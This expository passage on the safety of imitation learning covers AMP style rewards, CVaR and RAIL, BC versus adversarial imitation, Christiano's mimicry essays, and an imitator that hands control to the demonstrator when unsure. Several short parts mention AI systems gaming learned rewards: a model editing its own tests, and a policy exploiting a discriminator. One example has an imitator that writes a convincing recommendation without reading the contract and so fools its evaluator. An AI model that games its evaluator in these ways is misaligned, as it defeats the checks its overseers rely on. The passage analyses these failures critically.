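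$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{recorded}}\big[(d-1)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{robot}}\big[(d+1)^2\big]$$

plus a penalty on sharp changes in d around the recorded movements. The style reward is

$$r_{\text{style}} = \max\big[0,\; 1 - 0.25\,(d-1)^2\big].$$

Unlike GAIL's reward, this one has an upper limit. A score of 1 gives the maximum reward of 1, a score of 0 gives 0.75, and a score of −1 gives 0. Without the penalty, the optimal discriminator would give a score of 2D − 1, where D is the output of the best ordinary discriminator. The reward is then 1 − (1 − D)², so a movement that is three times as common in the recordings as in the robot's practice (D = 0.75) gets a reward of 0.94.

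The discriminator doesn't need to know the demonstrator's actions, so Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) could use a few seconds of motion capture of a German Shepherd to learn a style reward in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*. The resulting policies, trained without a complex reward function, worked on a real four-legged robot, used energy efficiently and changed gait naturally. BC couldn't have used the recording directly, because it doesn't include commands for a robot's motors.

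This is good evidence that a discriminator can replace a lot of reward design, but engineers still write the task reward and choose the weight of the style reward. If they add the two rewards together, a policy can give up some style for more speed whenever doing so increases the total.

The recordings also limit which movements the discriminator rewards as natural. A few seconds of trotting are unlikely to include a dog getting up after a fall, so the style reward may be low just when the robot needs an unusual movement to recover. A discriminator is also much harder to inspect than a penalty on motor force, whose value a person can read and check. It therefore seems sensible to keep explicit limits on anything that could break the robot or hurt someone, and to use the discriminator for qualities that are hard to specify.

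### The worst tenth of episodes

Average performance can hide rare but severe failures. Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017), in *RAIL*, ran GAIL policies and their experts for 250 episodes each on Hopper and Humanoid. On both tasks, the GAIL policies had a longer tail of very bad episodes than the experts.

They measured this tail with the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). Let Z be the cost of an episode, and let α be a confidence level such as 0.9. The *value at risk* (VaR) is the smallest cost that Z stays at or below with probability α. CVaR at level 0.9 is the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes.

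Suppose that out of 100 drives under one policy, 90 have a cost of 1, eight have a cost of 5, and two end in crashes with a cost of 50. The average cost is 2.3, and the VaR is 1 because 90% of drives have a cost no higher than that. The CVaR is (8 × 5 + 2 × 50)/10 = 14. A second policy with a cost of 2.3 on every drive has the same average, but its VaR and CVaR are both 2.3. Judging by VaR would therefore favour the policy that crashes.

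CVaR also has a form that is easier to optimise:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_\nu \Big\{ \nu + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z - \nu,\, 0)\big] \Big\}.$$

The best ν is the value at risk. At α = 0.9, the formula multiplies the part of any cost above ν by ten and ignores differences between costs below ν. Santara and colleagues' method, risk-averse imitation learning (RAIL), adds this formula to GAIL's objective with a weight between 0.25 and 0.75, and trains ν along with the policy and the discriminator.

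The published results are costs. With the sign reversed, they give the average total reward in the worst tenth of episodes:

| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −6.3 | −13.3 | −9.4 |
| Hopper | 2,675 | 1,348 | 3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,357 | 2,221 | 2,946 |
| Walker | 2,311 | 3,359 | 3,940 |
| Humanoid | 4,591 | 1,299 | 4,640 |

RAIL improved on GAIL's worst episodes in all five tasks, most of all on Humanoid, and trained almost as fast. However, each figure comes from only 50 episodes, so the average over the worst tenth covers just five. One early fall on Hopper can change that average by hundreds of points. This may explain why RAIL appears to outperform the expert on three tasks, and GAIL on Walker.

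The costs in RAIL's training objective come from the discriminator, because an imitation learner has no access to the true costs. If the discriminator fails to detect a dangerous state, RAIL won't count it as part of the tail. RAIL also needs bad episodes to learn from. For a failure that happens once in 10,000 drives, the policy would have to train for a very long time, and crash repeatedly, before the tail term could make the failure much rarer.

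Santara and colleagues' results show that good average performance isn't enough evidence to call a GAIL policy safe. They didn't test BC, so the results don't show whether GAIL's worst episodes are better or worse than a BC policy's.

### Practice that does damage

Unlike BC, AIL can crash a car during training, because the policy starts out driving badly and tries actions that the expert would never take. Gao and colleagues point out that each attempt on a real robot takes time, equipment, energy and often a person's effort to supervise or reset it. A failure can also damage an object or leave the robot stuck. Santara and colleagues acknowledge that RAIL has this problem too, because its policy is less risky only after training.

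BC moves some of the risk from training to deployment, because a clone's mistakes first have consequences when it drives on a real road. Engineers can reduce that risk by testing the clone in a simulator or with a safety driver, which takes far fewer episodes than training with AIL.

A simulator is the obvious way to make AIL's practice safe. It works well for legged robots, as the policy learned from the German Shepherd shows, probably because engineers can model a robot's body and the ground fairly accurately. Other people are harder to model. Waymo's experiments included a test on new routes in 4,406 busy scenes, in which the nearest eight road users either replayed their recorded paths or followed a separately trained policy that reacted to the car. The percentage of segments with a collision changed a lot:

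| Policy | Replayed traffic | Reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|
| BC | 32.29 | 17.22 |
| MGAIL | 15.70 | 9.48 |
| MGAIL with a BC loss | 14.09 | 7.27 |

More realistic simulated traffic lowered the BC policy's measured collision rate by almost as much as switching to MGAIL did, but the ranking of the three policies stayed the same. This suggests the simulator is more reliable for comparing methods than for estimating how often a car would crash.

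The policies trained with replayed traffic, so they never learned how real drivers respond to them. The simulated car can also move in ways that a real one can't, because its next state is its current state plus the action. Bronstein and colleagues expect a real vehicle to need a separate controller for following the policy's chosen path.

Moving practice into a simulator can create a new problem for the discriminator. If the demonstrations are real camera images and the practice images are rendered, the discriminator can tell them apart by the rendering alone, as it did with a gripper's colour. Waymo's policies used positions, speeds and map features instead of images, which probably leaves fewer such clues.

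Some tasks have no adequate simulator. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives the example of imitating a software company's sales representative over email. The imitator can't restart a relationship with a real client after a mistake, and no simulation could predict what all the clients will want.

Another safety reason to prefer BC applies even with a perfect simulator. BC only makes recorded actions more likely, whereas AIL searches for behaviour that scores well under a learned reward. That search can find behaviour that the reward wrongly scores highly, as it did for the language model trained against a frozen discriminator. A physical robot may do damage this way before retraining the discriminator corrects the error.

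The comparison changes if engineers plan to use reinforcement learning anyway. A policy could then exploit the reward with or without a discriminator, and adding one can help, as VARL did when a model could edit its own tests. When demonstrations are enough for the task, BC avoids reward exploitation altogether. Mohan and colleagues attribute BC's wide use in driving to its simplicity and scalability rather than to safety, so its popularity is weak evidence of which method is safer.

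### Christiano on imitation and its limits

Some alignment researchers have considered imitation as a way to build much more capable AI systems safely, because an AI that does only what its user would do in its place shouldn't do anything the user would find unacceptable. Paul Christiano, in *Against mimicry*, regards this as a sensible approach with serious flaws. The main difficulty is that an AI usually can't imitate a person exactly, so its behaviour depends on how it approximates that person.

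For example, an experienced driver might overtake a lorry on a mountain road by accelerating hard and then braking late and precisely. A clone that has learned the acceleration but not the braking will start the manoeuvre and fail to finish it. Staying behind the lorry would have been safer, even though it copies the driver less closely.

Christiano says the most obvious response is to maximise something even when the goal is imitation. The AI could maximise the quality of its outcomes, as in IRL, or a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. GAIL's discriminator is similar to such a rater. A policy trained this way can learn that overtaking leads to states the expert never visits, and stay behind the lorry instead. Christiano considers maximisation a sensible fallback, and the only one that researchers understood well when he wrote. But he wants to avoid the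 problems it can cause, so he thinks it is worth trying to fix direct imitation.

This argument helps explain why AIL is hard to classify as safe or unsafe. AIL aims to imitate the expert, which limits what the policy should end up doing, but it does so by maximising a score, which can exploit errors in that score. If the policy can match the expert and the discriminator can detect every difference, there is nothing to exploit. The risk comes from policies that fall short of the expert and discriminators that miss important differences.

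Christiano's Arbital essay *Mimicry and meeting halfway* compares imitation with choosing the actions that a user would rate most highly. Ratings suit weak systems, which are unlikely to fool the user, while imitation suits very powerful ones, which can reproduce what a person does. But practical AI systems will probably be very powerful in some respects and subhuman in others. A system might be unable to copy a human driver but still be good enough at searching to fool a rater, and then neither approach is safe on its own.

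"Meeting halfway" means that the human also adapts, by demonstrating behaviour that the system can copy. The driver, for example, could stay behind the lorry. Christiano thinks something like this already happens informally, since researchers tend to choose tasks that current systems can do. The approach assumes that the human knows what the system can copy and that this easier behaviour is good enough for the task.

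In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano describes imitation as a game with three players. Hugh is the human demonstrator, Arthur is the AI that imitates him, and Eva is a classifier that tries to tell them apart. In Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning, Eva can use only weighted sums of features. Either she finds one weighted sum that distinguishes Arthur from Hugh whatever strategy Arthur uses, or some random mixture of Arthur's strategies matches Hugh on every weighted sum.

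Eva can therefore choose her classifier before Hugh demonstrates anything, if she learns well enough to anticipate how he will approach the task. Hugh can inspect that classifier and plan his demonstration around it, without having to consider every classifier Eva could learn.

That would be a useful safety property, but GAIL lacks it. Its discriminator is a neural network that people can't easily read, and it changes in every round of training. Training such a network also isn't guaranteed to reach the clear result of the simpler game.

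Even an imitator that wins has matched the human only on what Eva can detect. Suppose Hugh reads a long contract and writes a one-page recommendation, while Arthur writes a convincing page without reading the contract. If Eva sees only the recommendations, she may not be able to tell them apart, and Arthur has no reason to read the contract. VARL's discriminator has a similar limitation, because it doesn't receive the model's reasoning. To overcome this limitation, Eva would need to see how Arthur produced the page or be able to check it against the contract.

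### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that uses neither a discriminator nor unsupervised practice. It learns while it works, in an environment that never restarts, and hands control to the demonstrator when it is unsure what she would do. At each step, it does the following:

1. It keeps a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a weight for how probable it is given her actions so far.
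2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps those whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models ranked at or above them. Here α is a very small number that the engineers choose.
3. For each action, it takes the *lowest* probability that any of the remaining models gives to that action.
4. It takes each action with that lowest probability. These usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to act.

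Suppose one model assigns probability 0.7 to the driver steering left and 0.3 to steering right, and another assigns 0.5 to each. The imitator uses the lowest value for each direction, so it steers left with probability 0.5, steers right with probability 0.3, and hands over with the remaining 0.2. If a third model assigns probability 1 to steering right, the lowest value for left drops to zero. The imitator then never steers left, and hands over with probability 0.7.

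In the three-state lane example, the log contains no driving at the edge. Models that fit the log equally well could make different predictions about whether the driver would hold or correct there, so the imitator would hand control to her. She would correct, and the imitator would learn from her action. Her action would also control the car, whereas in DAgger the expert may only label the state.

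Cohen and colleagues prove several results for this imitator. Let w be the weight that the true model of the demonstrator has at the start. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true model always stays on the shortlist. The chance of handing over at each step, θ, also has to fall over time, because

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Big] \le \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w} + 12\Big),$$

where |A| is the number of actions. If θ stayed at 0.1 forever, the left side would be infinite.

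The most important result for safety is that events that would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in control are also unlikely under the imitator, as long as the true model stays on the shortlist. The theorem holds without a list of dangerous events or a limit on how bad they can be, whereas most of the theory of imitation bounds an average loss. The imitator may fail to do some things that the demonstrator would do, but it rarely causes events that she wouldn't. Minimising the reverse KL divergence tends to have the same effect.

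However, the guarantee is weak in practice. The bound on an event's probability under the imitator is small only if the event is extraordinarily unlikely under the demonstrator. The limit on handovers is also very loose. Cohen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. With about half a million possible models and α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, or in roughly 4% of the 12,300 or so steps that called for a recommendation. No client left in 20 runs. These results are encouraging, but the theorem doesn't explain why the imitator asked for help so rarely, because its limit for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ queries if all the models start with equal weight.

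The proof makes several assumptions, and some are hard to satisfy:

- **The true demonstrator is on the list.** This is realizability. Cohen and colleagues accept that it is infeasible in many real settings, because a model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person.
- **The engineers choose α well.** It should be a few orders of magnitude smaller than w, which they don't know and have to estimate. A smaller α is safer, but dividing it by ten multiplies the limit on handovers by a thousand.
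- **An action has the same effect whoever chooses it.** The safety result fails if other people treat the AI differently from the demonstrator.
- **The demonstrator can act whenever the imitator asks.** A travel agent can answer later in the day, but on a fast road the driver has to take over at once. As handovers become rarer, she is also less likely to be paying attention when one comes.
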